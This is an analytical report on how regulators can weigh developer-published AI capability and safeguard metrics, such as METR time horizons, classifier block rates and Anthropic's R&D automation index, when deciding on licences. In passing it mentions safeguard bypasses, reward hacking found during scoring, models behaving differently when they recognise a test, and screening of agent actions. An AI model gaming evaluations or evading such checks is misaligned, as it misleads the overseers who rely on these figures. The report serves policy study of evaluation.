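# Developer-published capability metrics as evidence in AI licensing decisions

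## What developers publish and what a licensing decision needs to know

Companies that build large AI models publish figures on the models' scores on standard tests, the length of the tasks they can finish, the share of harmful requests their safeguards stop and, most recently, how much of the company's own research they carry out. Capability metrics measure what a model can do, and safeguard metrics measure how well its protections work. Developers produced these figures mainly for customers and other researchers. Governments have since begun to decide whether particular models may be released to the public, and the developer's own figures are often the most detailed evidence they have. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that information about the technology and its risks has come primarily from the companies.

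Two figures from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, illustrate the evidence available to a licensing official. In June 2026, Anthropic's launch post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) stated that a new safeguard blocks one reported bypass technique in over 99% of cases. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), the company announced in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Neither figure is enough to decide whether such a model may be released. The official would want to know how the safeguard performs against other techniques, what "leads" means, who did the counting, and what the company stood to gain from a higher or lower result.

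### Four kinds of figure

The most familiar capability metric is the benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a marking scheme, and the score is usually the share the model gets right. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun the code and reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' scores on this test rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Developers report most of their scores in the system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

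Because single benchmarks run out of hard problems, the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic calculated this index for Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability alarmed governments in April 2026, and *Over eight months of progress in two* infers from the result that the company made about half a year's normal progress in two months. It is less clear how much weight officials should give a high index. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. This gap between index and job performance is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is named after. Poor results on office tasks do not by themselves show that a model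 is safe, since it may still be very good at hacking.

Task-length measures are meant to be closer to real work. The nonprofit evaluator METR hires programmers, times them on a range of software tasks, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, one of METR's tasks, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, takes a human about eight hours. GPT-2 managed tasks of about two seconds, and GPT-5 managed tasks of around three hours. For Mythos Preview, METR reported "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic quotes this result along with METR's remark that it was near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. If a rule had set a limit at 20 hours, this result would not have shown whether the model was above or below it. METR publishes task lengths in its own reports, and developers repeat them in system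 cards and essays.

Developers publish safeguard block rates in system cards and launch posts. These rates usually come from tests of classifiers, small AI systems that watch a conversation and stop requests or answers they flag as harmful. The rate is the number of blocked attempts divided by the number of attempts, so it depends on which attempts the testers include. It doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless requests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded its new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests. The rate also doesn't measure an official's concern, which is how likely an attacker is to succeed over repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a person who tried 69 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once,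 since 0.99 to the power of 69 is about one half. Real attempts are not independent, and developers can ban people who keep trying, so this is a rough guide at best.

Some figures that look like block rates measure something else. Anthropic screens the actions of the AI agents on its main internal platform before they take effect, and Soni reported that it blocked about one in 47,000 in August 2026. That is a share of all the agents' actions, most of them presumably harmless, so it measures how often the screen blocks an action but not how much it misses.

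The newest kind of metric measures internal automation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives measures of how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that the company considers computing power among the easiest of these inputs to verify. Similar figures appear in risk reports, which developers publish periodically to argue that the risk from their models is acceptable. Anthropic's August 2026 report credited Claude with a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By October, the company was giving investors a figure for Claude's share of its code in a securities filing.

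Officials care about the automation of AI research and development because models that speed up the making of their successors could outpace the people who supervise that work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect automation in real use or its wider consequences, such as whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety. The evidence has to come from inside the companies, and *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the current supply depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

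### Licensing, disclosure, audit and liability

A licensing decision is an official decision that determines whether a developer may lawfully release a model, export it or keep it in use. What the decision is called matters little, since an export control that forces a company to withdraw a model has the same effect as a refused licence. Pre-release decisions are a broader category that includes any decision to allow, delay or limit a launch, even one that a developer makes under its own rules.

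A duty to publish is weaker, because the developer must publish certain information but may launch whether or not anybody finds it convincing. Most US state legislation on advanced AI works this way. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that the laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Disclosure duties may next extend to internal automation. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

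An audit requirement adds an outside check. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine state, European and industry frameworks, finds no agreement on whether to require one. Illinois makes outside evaluation compulsory, while under the final California and New York texts, developers need only disclose whether they used it. Even where an audit is compulsory, a developer can still launch after a bad report unless another rule attaches a consequence to it.

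In a liability case, a court decides who pays for a harm that has already happened, and a published figure becomes evidence of what the company knew and how careful it was. The court knows what went wrong, but a licensing official has to judge a model before most of its users have used it, and a mistake in either direction has serious consequences. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for every user in June 2026 because the model ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. A developer that has let people download a model cannot do this, so a licence granted in error would be close to irreversible.

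The United States moved towards government approval of model releases during 2026 without passing a licensing statute. President Trump's executive order of 2 June expressly declined to authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, which it lifted on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until the administration cleared a wider release in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes all this as licensing that is voluntary in name only. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating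 access to frontier AI models* (2026). The voluntary testing framework that the White House finalized in August might settle the argument, but officials disclosed neither the document nor its metrics (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers.

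### Four uses of a metric

The same number can do quite different jobs in an official's hands, and an error in it does different damage in each.

The least demanding use of a metric is to trigger closer scrutiny of models above a threshold, the value at which a duty or restriction begins. CSIS found that US bills mostly set thresholds using the amount of computation that went into training, together with cost or revenue. These are poor indicators of what a model can do, but a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary testing, so a crude metric may be good enough.

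OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a more ambitious threshold based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before its later training (lower is better). Under his proposal, developers would share a series of limits, defined by loss together with other measures. They would promise to stay below each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour was good enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own loss curve, but warned that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for limits. One is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns, among other things, to write code and solve science problems, so a limit on loss alone would miss whatever that stage adds.

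A metric can also be used to exempt models that score below a threshold. Errors are more serious in this case because a wrongly exempted model gets no further review. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training and computing time. Weak elicitation produces a low score even if nobody falsifies the results. The threshold can also move. One definition of the models covered by the White House framework, quoted by the Center for American Progress, includes those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced models, so a model's status depends partly on what its rivals have recently released. European rules reduce the risk of wrongful exemption somewhat by setting lower thresholds and letting regulators designate smaller models directly.

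To approve a system, an official has to judge how it will perform under conditions that nobody has tested yet, including attacks invented after launch. A high block rate against one technique is good evidence that the classifier blocks that technique. To rely on that figure for future attacks, the official also needs an argument that the tested attacks resemble future ones, or that other layers of protection will catch what the classifier misses.

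A regulator can refuse a licence on much less evidence than it needs to grant one. Blocked attempts can't prove that a safeguard will always hold, however many there are, but one successful bypass proves that it can fail. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes how the June controls on Anthropic's models followed reports that someone had bypassed the safeguards. A bypass may not justify refusal, though, if it gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get from weaker models. Anthropic made this argument, and has proposed scoring bypasses partly by how much they let a user do beyond what existing tools allow.

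### Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive

The burden of proof decides which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and it often matters more than the figure a developer publishes. Suppose a developer reports a 99% block rate against one technique and has no results for others. If the developer has to prove the model is safe, the official refuses the licence, but if the government has to prove it is dangerous, the model goes on sale. Lawyers distinguish this burden from the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be, and a licensing rule has to set both.

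US officials have been inconsistent about who bears the burden of proof. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke in spring 2026 of releasing models with major security implications only "after they've been proven safe", which would put the burden on the developer. CSIS notes that the June order then set up a voluntary programme, in which the developer is not formally required to prove anything.

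### Three conditions for relying on a figure

How much a regulator can rely on an applicant's own capability metric when deciding on a licence depends on whether the metric has been independently verified, whether its definition is stable, and whether the regulator allows for the applicant's incentives.

Independent verification is a check by a body that the developer does not control and that has enough access to find errors. Getting that access is usually the hard part. When outside organisations tried to test Fable 5 in June, it refused some prompts or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and on one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported. METR later had much more access, with about eleven weeks of internal data and staff interviews at Anthropic. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October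 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but an official with only the public version would have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

A definition is stable if the number means the same thing when a regulator sets a threshold and when a developer reports against it. Benchmarks often fail this test as they age. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models saturate, within months, evaluations meant to challenge them for years. Ambiguous wording can also make a definition unstable. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI assistance had not made its research twice as fast as it would otherwise be. Chan and Huamani reported that in November METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks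 around twice as fast as a year earlier. Both statements can be true because they compare different things, so an official applying a threshold of "twice as fast" would not know which comparison to use.

An applicant's incentives can affect both what it measures and how it interprets the results, because it chooses both. An outside critique, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, shows how much the conclusion can depend on the interpretation. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the fourfold gain it observed, or about fortyfold. If productivity means something like a speed-up in each person's work, Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough, and it cites another group's model that implies around eightfold. A fourfold gain is therefore close to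 a worrying threshold under Redwood's conversion but far from it under Anthropic's. This doesn't prove bad faith by Anthropic, but an official who accepts the company's conversion along with its figure lets the applicant decide how close the threshold is.

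## How a published metric is produced and defined

The producer of a capability metric decides which version of a model to test, which tasks to set, how much help to give it, how to score the results and combine the scores, and what to publish. Changing any of these choices can change the number even when the model stays the same. The size of this effect is easiest to see in METR's task-length measure, the time horizon, because METR documents its procedure and has measured some models before and after changing it.

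### From model to number

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. For most tasks, METR sets the length at the geometric mean of its contractors' successful times. It then fits a logistic curve to the AI model's results, which gives the chance of success p on a task of length t. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon, the length at which p is one half, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also publishes a horizon for 80% success, which is always shorter. If b were 1, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a rule that said only "time horizon" would leave a large gap for argument.

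The choice of model version matters because developers often sell several versions under one name. In METR's original series, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and the November 2023 version had one of 8.5 minutes, although the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. METR lists its Claude Mythos Preview result as being for an "early" version, so an official would have to ask what Anthropic changed afterwards. The product customers use can differ again, as it did when Fable 5 passed testers' prompts to an older model.

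The choice of tasks can have a larger effect. When METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, or 55%, and that of the November version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The gap between that version and the other GPT-4 version almost disappeared. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

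Elicitation then determines how much of a model's ability the test brings out. Testers place the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its interaction with the task. METR tries out scaffolds on a small development set, fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability, and then runs the main test with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. When it ran its old tasks in new testing software, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. Both models scored significantly higher in the old software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, but that could be chance. On the enlarged task set, the choice of software made very little difference, so these results are evidence of a modest effect on some models. They compare two competent set-ups, and a careless one could lower a model's score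 far more. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Scoring involves a good deal of judgement. METR runs each task six times and then searches for reward hacking, in which a model earns the marks without doing the intended work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores. Faults in the tasks are also common. In its January 2026 revision, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, about a third of the set in total. It says these tasks generally had confusing descriptions, errors in the scoring code or openings for reward hacking, although it had already put them through quality checks.

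Even with sound tasks, two reasonable marking schemes can give very different impressions. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a test of six models on Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average, but none of the six met the standard for an employee. A developer could accurately publish the first result and a critic the second. Small clerical choices also matter when there are few responses. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one in its February risk report.

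Someone then has to combine the scores, and the result depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's headline estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up is roughly twofold, but that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. This range matters for regulation, because a 1.1-fold speedup would leave hardly anything to regulate, while 2.9 would mean the company is improving its models almost three times as fast as before. Mistakes also happen at this step. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error that had affected its published measurements. The error was in its regularization, a statistical adjustment that restrains the fitted curve.

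Publication is the last step, and a figure can lose its definition there. Anthropic opened an essay on AI self-improvement by stating that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025". Later in the essay, Anthropic compares the second quarter of 2026 with the year 2024. These baselines differ because output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025. Anthropic also calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, a warning that people can easily leave out when they quote the number.

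Officials shouldn't treat a model's absence from a list of results as a sign that the model is weak. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in 2026 it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon. Developers can also create gaps deliberately by reporting only some of their results.

### Sampling error

A pass rate on a limited set of tasks is an estimate of how the model would do on similar tasks in general. If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of that share is

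sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model passes 40 of 50 tasks, its pass rate is 0.8 and the standard error is sqrt(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 5.7 percentage points. Two standard errors either side gives a range of about 69% to 91%. If a rule set its threshold at 75%, an official couldn't tell from this test which side the model was on. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

In a test it has published, Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, and asked various Claude models to suggest a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time, with standard errors of about 4.4 and 4.2 percentage points. If the two results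 were independent, the 13-point difference would have a standard error of about 6.1 points, making the difference a little over two standard errors. The evidence for a difference is probably somewhat stronger than that, since both models faced the same moments. The results don't show how often Claude would beat a researcher on ordinary decisions, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the human had room for improvement.

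Running the same tasks again reduces the uncertainty in a score less than adding the same number of new tasks would. METR found that on tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the tasks it always failed adds almost no information about other tasks of that length. Six runs of each of 228 tasks produce 1,368 results. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points if every run is counted as a separate observation, and 3.3 points if only the tasks are counted. The second figure is more accurate for claims about work outside the test.

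Time horizon estimates are even more uncertain. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, with a 95% range of 110 to 1,268. The enlarged task set gave an estimate of 320 minutes and a narrower range of 170 to 729. If a law restricted models with a horizon above eight hours (480 minutes), both central estimates would fall below the limit, but both ranges would extend above it. The model's status would then depend on whether the law used the central estimate or the upper end of the range, which is partly a choice about who bears the burden of proof.

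### Anthropic's R&D automation index

The choices behind a metric are harder to identify when a developer measures its own working practices. In an index published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. To produce the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks, grouped them into 542 nodes, and had Claude rate the extent of automation on a scale from AL0 to AL5.

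The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which proposed a detailed list of the tasks in AI research, modelled on a database of about 1,000 US jobs. Epoch AI's researchers listed over sixty tasks in six categories and rated each one themselves, a method they described as "quite subjective".

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1, marginal | AI occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
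| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | AI completes the task with little or no human involvement |

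Sampling error is a minor problem. If the 15,000 tasks were independent, the standard error of the 26% figure would be about 0.4 points. Tasks in the same node are probably alike, but even if each node counted as a single observation, the standard error would be only 1.9 points. The rise from under 1% to 26% is far too large to be due to sampling error. The exact August figure is much less certain than the rise, because it depends on the task weights, the boundaries between levels and the rater.

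A headline share is the total weight of the tasks that AI leads divided by the total weight of all tasks, so it depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose the 26% counted every task equally, and the tasks that AI led would take a person half as long, on average, as the others. Weighted by human time, the share would be 0.13/0.87, or about 15%. If the AI-led tasks would take twice as long as the others, it would be about 41%. Weighting by computing power or by importance to the next model would give other shares, and none of these weightings is obviously correct.

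The mix of tasks can also change because AI makes more work worth doing. Anthropic reported that Claude shipped over 800 fixes in April 2026 to reduce a class of software errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. If AI leads 200 of a company's 1,000 tasks and the company adds 80 AI-led tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, the AI-led share rises from 20% to 26%, even though no person has handed over any existing work.

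Levels 3 and 4 differ in degree, since in both AI does a large part of the task and a person intervenes. An engineer who asks for a general result and then corrects Claude several times in an afternoon could fall under either "close human direction" or supervision with corrections. If a slightly looser reading moved a tenth of the remaining 74% of work up to level 4, the headline figure would rise from 26% to about 33%. A rule based on this index would also have to state whether level 5 work counts as AI-led. Otherwise, a company could lower its "leads" figure by making its systems more autonomous.

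Errors by the rater, Claude, can also distort the index. Suppose the true share in August was 20%, and Claude correctly recognised 90% of the tasks that AI led but misclassified 10% of the others as AI-led. The reported share would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. The February result limits how large this error could be, because a rater that misclassified a tenth of all tasks as AI-led would have reported at least 10% that month, and the index was under 1%. That reasoning assumes that the same model rated both months with the same instructions, and that the tasks were equally easy to classify. The second assumption may not hold, since August probably had more work close to the boundary. The rise is therefore very likely to be real, but the August level could still be off by several points.

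An easy check would be to have people rate a random subset of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers. With 400 such tasks and 90% agreement, the standard error of the agreement rate would be 1.5 points. The company would need to publish the disagreements in each direction, since errors that cancel out distort the metric less than errors in the same direction.

Unlike a benchmark score, the index also depends on how staff choose to work. If they lead more of the work themselves, the index will fall even if the model's capabilities haven't changed. Anthropic acknowledges something close to this when it says it expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down. Wheatley reports that the company published its methods so that other developers could make the same measurements. However, two companies using identical methods could get different results from the same model if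 their mixes of work differ.

### What the number is a measure of

Construct validity is separate from precision, because a test can measure the wrong thing precisely. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why economic effects lag behind benchmark scores. Test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and they often set the difficulty to track progress over earlier AI systems instead of comparing models with people. Developers also sometimes train models towards the test. METR similarly warns that its own tasks are self-contained and come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the people it times lack the background knowledge of someone who already does the job. In follow-up work, it found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

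Two tests of whether AI can do research on its own gave very different results in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Claude-powered agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which models try to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they have never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

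Neither result disproves the other, and both have limits. In Anthropic's experiment, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. InnovationEval's early results rest on a single human technique, and one from a different paper might have been easier to match. An official who saw only the 97% figure would probably conclude that AI research was nearly automated, while one who saw only the 15% figure would probably conclude that it was a long way off. CSET considers existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring or forecasting such automation, and these two results support that view.

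Figures from inside a company also depend on what is being measured. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, yet by the company's index AI led only 26% of research and development in August. Writing code is only part of the job, and a person may have specified the work closely. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) defines full automation much more strictly, as the point at which the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% threshold "pretty arbitrary" and notes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast. If a statute restricted "automated AI research" without defining it, the company and the regulator would have to argue about which of these definitions to use.

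### Revision, saturation and moving thresholds

METR had good reasons to repair its task set, but the revision changed the apparent trend as well as individual scores. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so "time horizon" meant something slightly different in February 2026 than in December 2025. METR could re-measure only 14 of the 33 models in the old series, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A regulator might therefore be unable to find out whether a withdrawn model would have passed a revised threshold.

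A metric has to be revised once models saturate it. On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. After that, a better model gets much the same score as its predecessor. METR's time horizon has a less definite ceiling, which Mythos Preview reached at about 16 hours. The January task set had 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November METR had harder tasks, on which public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The horizon was then doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a model family at a quarter of a legal limit would reach it in a little over seven months, which is less time than many legislatures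 need to amend a law.

Some tests have no maximum score, so they can keep measuring progress for longer than tests with one. Before each release, Anthropic asks Claude to make a small training program run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. This test is narrow, however, and a 52-fold speed-up on one program is hard to convert into a level of risk.

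Developers can change thresholds as well as tests. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in its August 2026 risk report, when its clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rewrote two thresholds, and quotes the new wording of the one for novel weapons. That threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people seeking such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the risk report, Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to such people but do not meet the new threshold. It would have been hard to conclude that they did not meet the old one.

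Developers have a reasonable case for rewriting a threshold that models have already passed, since it no longer separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. But the change creates a problem for licensing officials, because "below the threshold" in August doesn't mean what it meant in February. At least the first report after a change should show findings under the old and new wording side by side.

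Other developers' thresholds are often too vague for anyone to notice when they change. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often rested on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so one company's weaker standard could lower everyone's. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened over time without clear justification, and observed that outsiders struggle to tell weakening from sensible adaptation when there is no change log. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a change log, a version number (3.4) and an effective date (8 July). These make changes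 easier to trace, though a regulator would still have to judge whether each change was justified.

### What a legal definition would have to fix

If a licensing rule is to use a capability metric, its text or an annex would have to settle at least the following points.

- The version of the model, with an identifier for the exact weights and a statement of whether safeguards were on during the test. The rule should also state how much a developer can change before it must test again.
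- The task set, by version number, with a procedure for removing faulty tasks. Keeping some tasks private would make it harder for developers to train towards them.
- The elicitation budget, meaning the permitted scaffolds and tools, the number of attempts, any extra training, and the minimum spending on computing. A minimum matters more than a maximum if the purpose is to establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability.
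- The scorer and the scoring rules, including the treatment of partial credit, missing answers and reward hacking. If an AI model does the scoring, its version needs fixing too, along with a required rate of agreement with human raters.
- The date of the test and the date on which the result expires, since better scaffolds can raise the performance of a model whose weights haven't changed.

The rule must also specify the formula for combining the scores and whether the threshold applies to the central estimate or to one end of the uncertainty range. For a time horizon, it would have to specify the success rate.

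A frozen task set will saturate, and a frozen scaffold will fall behind what users can build. One way to manage this is to schedule revisions and run the old and new versions on the same models, as METR did with 14 models. The regulator could then restate the threshold on the new scale. It would have to do so openly, because METR's revision raised GPT-5's result by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 11%, so no single conversion factor would have been right for both.

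## Incentives to overstate or understate, and the penalties for doing so

A developer can get several defensible numbers from one model by changing the tasks, the scoring or the elicitation, and it usually decides which number to publish. Its interests are likely to influence that choice even if nobody falsifies anything. Those interests can conflict. A company that sells a model to software firms wants it to look powerful to customers but harmless to the regulator deciding whether to allow its release.

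### How the audience changes the direction of bias

Customers and investors reward high capability, so a developer choosing between two reasonable test set-ups has a commercial reason to report the higher score. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an investor note written before Anthropic went public, gave the company 9.0 for the durability of its competitive advantage and cited Claude Opus 4.8's score of 69.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. PitchBook thought Anthropic's coding product mattered more than the benchmark, but a ten-point lead still helps a company raise money.

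With a regulator, the developer has the opposite incentive. If a rule restricts models above a capability threshold, a low capability score and a high block rate both help the applicant. A developer may get a low score without deciding to mislead anyone, because thorough elicitation costs money and staff time, and a developer that expects a high score to delay its launch has little reason to pay for it.

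Anthropic published its eightfold figure for code output in a public essay, where it would impress customers. Its statement that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research appeared in a risk report, where it would reassure people worried about danger. This placement is weak evidence of bias, because the two figures measure different things and Anthropic warned in the essay that the eightfold figure was an overstatement. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* adds that the company also thought its staff had guessed too high in the survey behind its fourfold estimate. A company that cared only about impressing customers would have left out both remarks.

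Warnings of danger are harder to interpret. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The economic argument is that compliance has fixed costs, which a large company can absorb more easily than a small one. Another accusation is that warnings serve as advertising, because people may assume that a frightening model is also powerful. The Decoder mentions critics who called the publicity around Mythos "fear-based marketing". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that Anthropic was selling Claude as a productivity revolution while warning that the world might need an emergency brake, and leaves open whether this was principle or positioning.

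Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that SB 53, the California law the company had supported, exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, though it doesn't rule out an advantage over large rivals with smaller safety teams. Anthropic has also sometimes sought weaker rules. In 2024 it asked California legislators to amend an earlier bill, SB 1047, to remove enforcement before any harm had occurred. That would be an odd request from a company that wanted strict rules to burden its competitors. Warnings can also harm the company that issues them, since a government that believes them may restrict that company's models, as the US government did in June 2026.

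Anthropic's leaders may believe what they say. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Developers can sincerely believe a warning and still profit from it, so an official doesn't need to determine their motive. A danger estimate published in support of new rules could be too high, and an official shouldn't treat it as a cautious minimum just because it comes from the developer.

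Anthropic faced these pressures in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026 as part of its S-1, the form that US companies file before selling shares to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", compared with 15,600 words in Meta's filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nevertheless concluded that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", because it mentioned extinction only briefly and treated most problems of controlling AI as routine. Both descriptions fit the prospectus, because a long list of risks can still give little space to the worst one.

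Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the newsletter The State of AI explained that a blunt warning would give plaintiffs' lawyers and short sellers a document to quote, while an understatement could later look like concealment. Investors did not seem put off by the prospectus's warnings. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion in November at $83 a share, and the shares closed their first day 17% higher. The price mostly reflects expected profits, so it is poor evidence of whether the warnings helped or hurt.

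Courts and historians often give more weight to a statement that harms the person making it. Officials can apply the same principle to metrics, but only if they know which audience the developer had in mind. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure how well its models follow human intentions "may decline". The admission looks damaging, but it also protects the company from investors who might later say they weren't warned. A high figure for automated research hurts a developer facing limits on automation but would help one looking for investors. Before giving a figure more weight for candour, an official would have to find out what the company was selling or applying for when it published the figure.

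### Publishing the best of several results

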